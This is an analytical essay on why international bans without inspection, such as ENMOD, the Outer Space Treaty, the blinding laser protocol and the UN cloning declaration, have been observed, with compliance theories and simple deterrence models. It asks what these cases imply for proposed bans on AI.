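# Why Bans on New Technologies Are Kept Without Inspection, and Whether That Could Work for AI

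## What the bans forbid and what they provide instead of inspectors

An anticipatory ban is a prohibition that states agree on before a technology is in wide use. Governments have concluded several since the late 1950s, mostly about weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, or ENMOD, outlaws using the weather and other natural processes as weapons. A protocol of 1995 outlaws the use of lasers built to blind, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on its members to prohibit human cloning. None of these texts gives outsiders the right to inspect a laboratory, launch site or clinic. Even so, as far as the public record shows, hardly anyone has done what they forbid.

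It is odd, on the usual view of arms control, that these bans held without inspectors. A weapon worth banning is presumably worth having, so a state that gives it up while a rival secretly builds it ends up worse off than if there had been no agreement. This is why so many negotiations have involved long arguments about who may inspect which sites. The usual view was plainly right about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union broke on a large scale. An explanation of why the other bans held also has to explain why that one did not.

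Governments and researchers have proposed outright bans on certain uses of artificial intelligence, or on building certain kinds of AI system. They disagree about whether such bans would be of any use without inspectors.

### Terms

Inspection means giving outsiders access to sites, equipment or records under an agreement so that they can check compliance. Verification is broader and covers any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement, such as visiting a factory or photographing it by satellite.

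National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to watch others without their help. The phrase comes from the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (West and Doucet, 2022) recounts that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement both prohibited interference with national technical means, a term widely taken to refer to military reconnaissance satellites. Neither superpower let the other's inspectors in under those agreements.

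An unverified ban is one whose text provides for no inspections and no standing body to check compliance. The term describes only the text, so states may still watch each other closely.

Observance means that nobody has done the forbidden thing, whatever the reason. Compliance is observance that the ban itself helped to cause. For example, the negotiators of ENMOD listed earthquakes and tsunamis among the things a party must not inflict on another, and no state is known to have attacked another with either since the convention came into force in 1978. But no armed force has been able to set off a destructive earthquake at a place of its choosing, so there would have been no earthquake attacks even without the convention. To credit a ban with compliance, one needs evidence that some state could have done the forbidden thing, had a reason to do it, and held back at least partly because of the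 ban. Rainmaking is a better test than earthquakes because the United States had already tried it as a weapon in Southeast Asia, in Operation Popeye.

### The four texts

| Ban | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What a party can do if it suspects a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD (1977) | Hostile use of environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party | 78 parties | Consult; ask for a committee of experts; complain to the Security Council |
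| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV (1967) | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space | 118 parties | Consult; watch by its own means; visit stations on the Moon, but not objects in orbit |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 parties | Nothing under the protocol itself; since 2006, consult under the parent convention |
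| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Human cloning, so far as it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life | Nobody | Nothing; enforcement depends on national law |

ENMOD has the fullest procedure of the four. The superpowers agreed in July 1974 to hold talks on the subject, and by August 1975 they had submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The General Assembly approved the resulting convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

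The ban applies only to conduct that meets three tests, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). The purpose must be hostile, another party must suffer destruction, damage or injury, and the effects must be at least one of widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as months or about a season, and "severe" as serious or at least significant harm to people, to a country's natural or economic resources, or to other things of value. Research and peaceful weather modification remain legal.

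The convention also does nothing for states that have not joined, and most have not. Its 78 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom, but not France. According to the ICRC lawyers Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026) in *ENMOD*, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged in October 2024 to consider joining.

A party to ENMOD that suspects a breach can first consult the other state. It can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which makes findings of fact and offers expert views but has no right to enter any state's territory. It can also complain to the Security Council, which may open an enquiry. If the Council then decides that a violation has put a party in danger, the other parties have promised to assist that party on request. This last route is weak because each of the Council's five permanent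 members can veto an enquiry, and four of the five are parties to the treaty.

There is no sign that anyone has ever convened the committee or lodged a complaint. The ICRC's factsheet describes both routes and mentions no use of either, though it is short and could have left one out. The parties have also made little use of the convention's other procedures. They have held two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and when the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than the required ten said yes.

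Lawyers disagree about what the ban covers, and the explanation for this silence depends on the answer. The common reading is that it covers only exotic techniques, such as steering cyclones. If that is right, nobody has complained because nobody has been able to use them. A broader reading also includes cruder methods, provided that changing the environment is the aim and not a side effect. The parties moved some way towards the broader reading in 1992, when the second review conference agreed that hostile use of herbicides falls under the ban if it meets the three tests.

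The record looks less clean on the broader reading. The destruction of the Kakhovka Dam in 2023 flooded much of southern Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the convention, and if Russia breached the dam on purpose, it may well have broken it. But any complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The *Outer Space Treaty*, in force since 10 October 1967, has more parties than ENMOD but sets out fewer procedures. The first paragraph of Article IV bans parties from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them in outer space in any other way. The second reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. Neither paragraph forbids a ballistic missile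 that crosses space on its way to a target, since it is never placed in orbit, or a warhead kept on the ground beside a rocket that could put it in orbit.

Article XII of the treaty gives parties a right of visit. Parties must open their stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice, but only those "on the moon and other celestial bodies", according to the text reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. That phrase limits the whole list, so the article doesn't cover satellites orbiting the Earth. No party has a right to approach a satellite, open it or examine it before launch. The right of visit therefore helps to police the peaceful use of the Moon, but it doesn't help to enforce the ban on weapons in Earth orbit, where such weapons would be of most military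 use.

The Outer Space Treaty offers little help to a government worried about weapons in orbit. Article IX lets it request consultations when another party's planned activity threatens harmful interference with its own, but this rule covers weapons only incidentally. Under Article XI, parties agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, though only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and the launching state judges what is feasible. The treaty creates no committee and designates no one to receive complaints. Governments must therefore rely on national technical means, as the United States had in effect already decided to do when President Kennedy dropped the demand for inspection.

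The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) at first had no compliance procedure. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states can attach rules on particular arms. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations has counted 109 parties. They may not use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses.

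The ban covers any weapon designed to blind, even if it also has other combat functions. It does not cover blindness caused incidentally by a range-finder or by a laser aimed at optical equipment. A party can develop, build and stockpile blinding lasers without violating the protocol.

Negotiators left that gap knowingly. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the issue for the ICRC, recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that ten states wanted to forbid production as well. Four spoke against this, arguing that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that the checks would have to be intrusive. So the conference forbade use and transfer, and postponed the question of production to a later meeting.

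Austria had also proposed a mild article under which parties would consult each other about problems of interpretation and application. India strongly supported it and few states objected, but the delegates had used up their time on the rule about precautions with ordinary military lasers, and nobody pursued it. Doswald-Beck still counts the protocol as the first since 1868, when governments renounced small exploding bullets, to ban a weapon before it was used on the battlefield. American and Chinese laser programmes were close to production at the time.

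Eleven years later, in 2006, the parties to the parent convention added a weak form of the missing procedure, a compliance mechanism that applies to all the convention's protocols, as UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006) records. Some states had asked for one as early as the original negotiations of 1978 to 1980. Under the mechanism, as set out in UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*, parties undertake to consult each other about concerns, directly or through the Secretary-General. They also submit national reports on matters such as legislation and the instruction of their armed forces, and a pool of experts can assist on request. The mechanism does not provide for inspections. The following review conference told the chairpersons of the annual meetings to encourage higher rates of reporting, which suggests that many governments were not submitting their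 reports.

The cloning text is weaker still, because it is not binding. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to outlaw every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in a given kind of cloning can read the phrase as permission.

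The UN settled for a non-binding declaration against human cloning after efforts at a binding treaty failed, largely over research, as UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports. The Bush administration wanted a worldwide ban on all cloning, while other governments wanted to ban the cloning of babies but keep allowing cloned embryos in the laboratory. Britain voted against the declaration because it wanted to keep allowing this research, and said its own would continue, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

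Scientists are bound by national law, which varies from country to country. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The United States, despite its campaigning, had no federal statute against cloning a child when it voted for the declaration. Where a country has a law, the police or a licensing authority can enter a clinic and seize its records. No outsider can do that under ENMOD or the laser protocol. In countries without a law, cloning a child may be legal.

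### How many agreements have no oversight

An anticipatory ban can have inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets observers from certain parties inspect any station in Antarctica, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, lets parties observe one another's activities there. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements that can help show whether the four bans are unusual in having no inspectors.

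Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from the years 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, where an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency has rights of access and can confirm what states report;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
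- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism follows;
- no oversight of any kind.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about fifty, so a ban without inspectors is not unusual. By these definitions, ENMOD would be a consultation agreement. The laser protocol would have started in the last group in 1995 and moved to self-reporting in 2006, at least on paper. The Outer Space Treaty is hard to classify because it provides rights of access on the Moon but not much more than consultation in Earth orbit. The cloning declaration can't be classified this way because it is neither a treaty nor about arms.

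States have also made fewer new agreements with inspections since the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 with independent verification in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues expect military AI to be harder to oversee than most weapons, because developers can work on civilian hardware and an army can use a model built for logistics to choose targets.

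Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice, and argue that nothing slows the collapse of agreements without enforcement mechanisms once trust is lost. They may be right, but the count cannot establish this because it does not measure whether states kept the agreements. Testing the claim would require knowing how many of the fifty or so agreements with the least oversight were later broken, and how many of the inspected ones were.

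Even those figures would need careful interpretation, because states press for inspectors only where they expect cheating. Sometimes, as with the laser protocol, they narrow the ban until it seems to need no inspectors. That selection alone could explain a low rate of breaches among unverified bans.

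## Four explanations of why bans without inspection are kept

The good record of bans without inspection may simply reflect which technologies states chose to ban. There are three competing explanations. Rival states may watch each other closely enough without inspectors, and each may expect the other to respond to a breach. Stigma, habit and professional conscience may hold people back even when nobody is watching. Or the record may be worse than it looks, because some breaches have stayed secret and states have never been seriously tempted to break some of the bans.

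More than one of these explanations could apply to the same ban. For example, an army that only half wants a weapon may give it up over a small risk of exposure. It still matters which explanation is the main one, because a ban that held only because the weapon was useless is weak evidence that a ban on something governments badly want would hold.

### States ban what they do not want

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists reported that states mostly keep their treaties, and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but argued that states may comply because their treaties require little of them. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by three quarters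 and a rival district has not, yet she hears very few mistakes at concerts in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that an orchestra with little time to rehearse picks easier music.

Governments also choose treaties that they will keep. They seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect each other to break, so most existing treaties are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because nobody gains much by cheating, while deep treaties need a good deal. A long record of keeping shallow treaties is therefore no evidence of whether states would keep deep ones.

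Downs and colleagues illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Either country does better in the short run by cheating on an agreed cut, and as the cut deepens, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a cut of 5 per cent, the threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent even permanent retaliation is not enough. The figures are illustrative, but a similar limit will appear wherever the temptation to cheat grows fast enough relative to the shared benefit.

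The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit this account. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, seven years later, allowed 40 per cent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads and 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons in total. Later agreements fit less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues doubted that these cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. This argument applies better to START, signed in July 1991, than to the INF Treaty, signed in 1987 while the Soviet state was still intact.

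Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to particular weapons. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Bullets that leave glass in the body are horrible because X-rays cannot find the fragments, and armies can easily do without them because they offer no special advantage. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

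Some sceptics go further and argue that anticipatory bans have no effect, because they prohibit only what militaries had already decided not to buy. A state needs means, motive and opportunity to break a ban, and the sceptics point out that for every ban on the usual list, states lacked at least one of the three. No country could easily have afforded a military base on the Moon. A state with missile submarines had little reason to put warheads in orbit, and soldiers who can shoot an enemy have little reason to blind him with a laser.

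This argument is hard to refute, partly because it is hard to test. If nobody built a weapon, anyone can claim that nobody wanted it, and Downs and colleagues admitted that researchers can rarely observe directly what a state wants. Avoiding circular reasoning requires evidence from before the ban, such as budgets, prototypes or staff studies, that the armed forces saw little use for the weapon.

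Military value also differs between countries and changes over time. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Britain defended expanding bullets, known as dum-dums, as necessary in its colonial wars. Other governments favoured a ban partly because it would hurt Britain most. Britain, worried about its reputation, gave way by 1907, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. This case is evidence against the view that states only renounce weapons they have no use for.

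Aerial bombing is a better example for them. The 1899 conference prohibited dropping explosives from the air for five years, when the only way to do it was from balloons, which were inaccurate. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing the ban, and the renewal was never generally ratified. Britain supported renewal because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy.

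### Rivals watch each other and would answer a breach

A ban can hold even where states want the weapon, if each can see what the others are doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) worked out when this is possible. They note that governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, much of it to offset rivals' spending, and that two rivals would both be richer if they could agree to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can always open its bases and factories to the other side.

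In their model one state may arm in secret, and another watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. They call an agreement a closed deal if the watching state has to rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepts, and an open deal if the other state lets it in or hands over information. A closed deal can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλW − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and has a chance λ of producing the weapon within one period, and W is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left-hand side is what that state stands to lose. R is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and the watching state can offer up to R as a reward for restraint. It withdraws the reward if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the effort fails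 but is detected, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the next period relative to the present one.

How good unilateral monitoring needs to be therefore depends on how tempting it is to build the weapon. Occasional glimpses are enough if the weapon would take years to build and change little, but the rival must be nearly certain of catching the attempt if a state could build it quickly and gain a great deal. Monitoring is also harder when the weapon resembles civilian equipment, so Coe and Vaynman expect closed deals to work better for warships than for cyber weapons of similar importance.

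Where a rival cannot see enough from outside, inspectors could in principle supply the missing information, but they also see more than they came to check. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the watching state can use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then there is no deal. In their model, some deal would always be possible without this trade-off, however strong the temptation.

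Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputes were mostly about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

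Britain resisted inspection between the world wars for more ordinary reasons. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would see how far its stocks of war material had run down, and the government worried that France would then stop trusting Britain to protect it.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own factories on those terms. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

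If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments deliberately leave inspectors out of a treaty when they can already see enough without them, because inspections would then expose their secrets and gain them little.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked which technologies allow this. They examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases. For each they asked how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who enters a shipyard to check one battleship also sees other vessels. The answers produce four situations:

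- Military uses are easy to distinguish and the technology has few applications. Long-range missiles after 1970 are an example. Monitoring is easy and exposes little, so prospects for agreement are best here.
- Military uses are easy to distinguish but the technology is everywhere, as with warships and aircraft. States mostly rely on their own intelligence, or tightly limit what inspectors may see.
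- Military uses are hard to distinguish but the technology has few applications, as with nuclear material. States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of the armed forces.
- Military uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is everywhere, as with drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections and cannot afford them.

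Vaynman and Volpe class laser weapons and the satellites of the 1960s as easy to distinguish, so two of the bans without inspectors cover things that rivals could hope to recognise from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found in the dead zone, and they regard it as flawed because nobody could verify it. These cases fit the idea that watching from outside can replace inspection. But Vaynman and Volpe studied whether states reached agreements and what monitoring they chose, not whether states kept the agreements, and a treaty that looks easy to monitor may still fail.

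The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which capped the number and size of large warships but had no inspectors, show the uses and limits of watching from outside. Coe and Vaynman count them as a success. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. But Downs and colleagues describe the Washington treaty as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. They also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as announced, although Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

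The two accounts are compatible, since foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. States mostly kept the limits that others could check and stretched the rest. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

Deterrence requires more than detecting a breach. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, argued that the risk of detection will not stop a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He raised the same point in the title of a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) returned to in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

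Iklé distinguished between restoring the balance and punishing the violator. If the injured state only rebuilds what it gave up, the violator has little to fear, because it may stay ahead and at worst ends up where it would have been without a treaty. To deter it, the other states must be ready to spend more than they did before the treaty and to risk a fiercer arms race. Iklé doubted that they would. He expected the public to forget the violation and the injured government to be unwilling to risk its other plans over something already done.

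Roberts adds that when a ban has many members, a breach usually threatens only a few of them, and the rest may not care enough to act. He found that East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, examines four breaches and the responses to them: German rearmament after Versailles, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, and North Korea. Inspectors had worked in three of the four countries under the agreements concerned, so an inspection clause doesn't guarantee compliance either. Only the radar fell under a treaty that relied entirely on outside observation.

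In war, the threatened response to a violation is often to do the same thing back. Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, argues that much of the law of war developed this way. On this account, the rules bind states that have accepted the same obligations, and one side's breach can release the other. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas, they declared that it would stop binding them if other countries broke it.

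The political scientist James Morrow studied violations in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report that he found a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped by settling in advance what both sides would refrain from, but he concluded that one side rarely held back alone. This supports the idea that bans depend on expected retaliation, at least when the victim can recognise a violation and respond in kind, which it cannot do if the violation is a secret stockpile.

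### Stigma, habit and professional conscience

The people who reported high compliance with treaties in the early 1990s did not attribute it to fear. The best known were the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote at length. They argued that governments seldom break treaties as a deliberate policy, and that most breaches come from vague wording, a state's lack of money or competent officials, or social and economic changes that nobody could control. They recommended talking, helping and clearing up misunderstandings, and thought punishment mostly did harm because it invited retaliation. They still valued transparency, because a government that expects its breach to be discovered expects to gain less from it.

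On this account, a ban lasts because the government that accepts it makes it part of its own routines. Once a state has joined, officials write the rule into manuals, lawyers apply it to new equipment, and officers spend their careers in a service that doesn't use the weapon. The American armed forces still review the legality of every new bullet, using the principle against unnecessary suffering that governments first set down in 1868. To break the rule, somebody would have to reverse these routines and explain why.

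Campaigners can discredit a new weapon by associating it with an old one. The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the rejection of chemical weapons, calls this grafting. Before the laser ban, the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet comparing blinding lasers with the gas that blinded soldiers in the First World War. An article on the ICRC's law and policy blog calls the technique "borrowed shock", since lasers had not yet produced victims of their own. Expanding bullets were similarly associated with explosive ones. They did not explode, so the wording of the 1868 ban on explosive bullets did not cover them, but British ministers struggled to persuade anyone that using them was consistent with the spirit of the ban.

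The best evidence for stigma comes from nuclear weapons, which no ban covered for most of their history. Since 1945, several nuclear-armed states have fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons, and none has used one. Neither low military value nor fear of nuclear retaliation explains this well. Lamberth and Scharre accept that norms played a role in this "nuclear taboo" (the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's phrase), but they call it a rare exception and suspect that it is weakening.

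The case of gas is less clear. Revulsion or fear of retaliation could explain why the major powers in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that could not respond with gas, which suggests that fear mattered a great deal. Price himself observed that governments had found it easy to renounce asphyxiating shells in 1899 because they assumed they would not need them.

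Bombing shows that people can feel a stigma and override it. When French aircraft carried out a large raid on German factories in 1915, France defended the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas, which suggests that it felt some shame about bombing. It still bombed, as did every other major power in that war. Stigma seems to work best when countries have little to gain from using a weapon, which makes this explanation hard to separate from the argument that nobody wanted the weapon in the first place.

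Professional conscience can do most to strengthen a ban when the forbidden act needs rare skills, as cloning a child would. If the few people who could do the work refuse, a government or a clinic has to find others, who may be less competent. If any of these people talks, outsiders learn of the breach without a satellite or an inspector.

### The record may be worse than it looks

The first three explanations assume that the bans have a good record, but outsiders infer that record partly from the absence of reported breaches. Governments that monitor others keep their methods secret, and most people will never be able to assess for themselves what the monitoring can do, according to a 1985 history of verification published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. An outsider who hears of no breach cannot easily tell whether there was none, whether the monitors missed one, or whether a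 government knows of one and prefers to keep quiet.

Silence is stronger evidence that a ban has been kept when a breach would have been likely to come out. As an illustration, suppose someone starts out thinking a ban is as likely to have been broken as kept. If a breach would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public, years of silence should lower their estimate that the ban has been broken from 50 to about 41 per cent. If the chance would have been 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. Bans differ in this respect. For example, it would be hard to hide soldiers blinded by a laser, but a farmer cannot tell whether somebody caused the rain.

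Governments have both missed banned weapons programmes and suspected ones that had already stopped. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after 1991 while UN inspectors were in the country. Coe and Vaynman recount that it came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence learned from this how well Iraq could hide things, and in 1997, 1999 and 2002 it judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, when the programmes had in fact stopped.

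Roberts concludes from four decades of arms control that some states sign agreements intending to cheat. This is a reason not to treat a signature as evidence that a state intends to comply.

A ban may also be unbroken because no one has been seriously tempted to break it, as with ENMOD's rule against earthquake attacks. Counting the years it has been in force then exaggerates its strength. There may have been few real temptations to break most anticipatory bans, and there may have been none to break some of them.

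### Gain, detection, punishment and stigma in one inequality

The first three explanations each point to a different term in the same calculation. Let G be what a party would gain by breaking the ban while others keep it, after its own costs. This is its incentive to defect. Let p be the probability of timely detection, meaning discovery early enough for others to cancel the gain. Let L be the loss it suffers if they catch it, from sanctions, retaliation or disgrace. And let S be a standing cost that it bears whether or not anyone finds out, such as the conscience of its officials and the difficulty of recruiting people for shameful work. A breach pays when

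(1 − p)G − pL − S > 0

With probability 1 − p the party keeps its gain G, and with probability p it loses the gain and suffers the penalty L. It bears the standing cost S either way. People who think states ban only what they do not want claim that G is small. Those who stress watchful rivals claim that p and L are large enough, and those who stress stigma claim that S is large enough. People who doubt the record question whether the left-hand side has always been negative.

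For illustration, suppose that G = 2, p = 0.3, L = 5 and S = 1, with G, L and S in arbitrary units. The sum is 1.4 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.1, so a breach is not worthwhile, even though the others would catch it less than one time in three. If the weapon becomes much more valuable, with G = 50 and everything else unchanged, the sum is 35 − 1.5 − 1 = 32.5, and the same monitoring, penalty and stigma fall far short of deterring a breach.

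Better detection could still save the ban. The two sides balance when p = (G − S)/(G + L), which is 49/55, or about 0.89. For the weapon worth 2, the formula gives 1/7, or about 0.14. Monitoring that was adequate for decades can therefore become inadequate only because the banned technology has become more useful.

All of this assumes that the others detect the breach in time. If they discover it only after the party has secured its advantage, they can punish the party but cannot take the gain away. The test then becomes G − pL − S > 0, where p is now the chance that the breach is ever detected.

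| Gain | When others find out | Value of a breach at p = 0.3 | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | In time to cancel the gain | −1.1 | 0.14 |
| G = 2 | Too late | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| G = 50 | In time to cancel the gain | 32.5 | 0.89 |
| G = 50 | Too late | 47.5 | No value is enough |

*Illustrative figures, with L = 5 and S = 1 throughout.*

Late detection hardly matters when the gain is small. But when the gain is 50, a party certain to be exposed would still come out 44 ahead. To deter it, the penalty would have to rise to at least 49 if exposure were certain, or about 163 if the probability of exposure were 0.3. Iklé worried that governments would not impose penalties nearly that large. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about large temptations because in their model the watching state can offer a reward for restraint and withdraw it when it detects cheating. Losing that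 reward would count as part of L in the inequality, and the reward would have to be very large.

Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, used a similar comparison at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and added the risk of false accusation. An innocent state that expects accusations anyway has less reason to stay innocent. They ranked the outcomes for the inspected state, with 1 for undetected cheating and 0 for a false accusation. If V₂ is the value of being caught and V₃ that of complying in peace, the state complies when

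x(1 − V₂) + yV₃ > 1

where x is the chance that the monitors catch a cheat and y the chance that they leave an honest state alone. Suppose that V₂ is 0.2 and V₃ is 0.6. If the monitors never accuse the innocent, they need to catch just over half of all cheating. If they wrongly accuse an honest state one time in five, they need to catch 65 per cent. Making a detector more sensitive does not always strengthen deterrence, since it may mostly produce more false alarms.

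Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a party's decision whether to cheat depends on how it perceives them. Within one government, the general who wants the weapon, the scientist who would build it and the minister who would have to explain it may each put a different value on S.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all account for a ban that nobody has broken. They differ over what else one should find.

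| If the main reason is that | One should find | It would count against this to find |
|---|---|---|
| nobody wanted the thing | little military interest before the ban, and as much restraint among states that never joined | programmes with money and support that ended because of the ban |
| rivals were watching | governments that relied on their ability to see a breach, and cheating mainly where they could not | restraint where a breach would have been secret and safe |
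| stigma and habit held people back | officials who gave up something they thought useful, and insiders who refused or spoke out | large secret programmes whose staff worked on without much protest |
| the record is overstated | breaches that emerge late, through defectors or archives, and few real temptations | open archives and thorough searches that turn up nothing, though the temptation was real |

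Timing helps to distinguish between low military value and stigma as explanations. If an armed force lost interest in a weapon years before anyone campaigned against it, the campaign probably had little effect. If the force was still asking for money when politicians cancelled the project, they cancelled it for reasons other than military value. Cases are harder to judge when military interest and public tolerance faded together.

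One way to tell stigma from fear of rivals is to look at how states treat opponents who cannot detect a breach or respond to it. A government that worries only about retaliation should be willing to use a banned weapon against a weak enemy, as Italy did in Ethiopia. If it holds back even against such an enemy, fear of retaliation in kind cannot be the reason.

Changes in the gain are rare, but they are the most useful test of these explanations. G rises when a technology improves or a substitute disappears. If states kept a ban because the technology had little value, the ban should then start to fail, as the ban on bombing from the air did between 1899 and 1907. If they keep it because of good monitoring and a credible response, or because of deep revulsion, it should survive a moderate rise. An especially hard test for stigma is a case where a state badly wanted the weapon and had good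 reason to think that nobody would see it, because only stigma could have restrained it.

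## Did states give up weapons they wanted? Weather warfare and blinding lasers

If states ban only weapons they do not want, their records from before the ban should show little interest in them. Weather warfare and blinding lasers are good tests of this because in both cases somebody had built something that worked, at least to some extent. The United States seeded clouds over enemy supply routes for six rainy seasons before it negotiated ENMOD. Months before governments adopted the laser protocol in October 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy one of its own.

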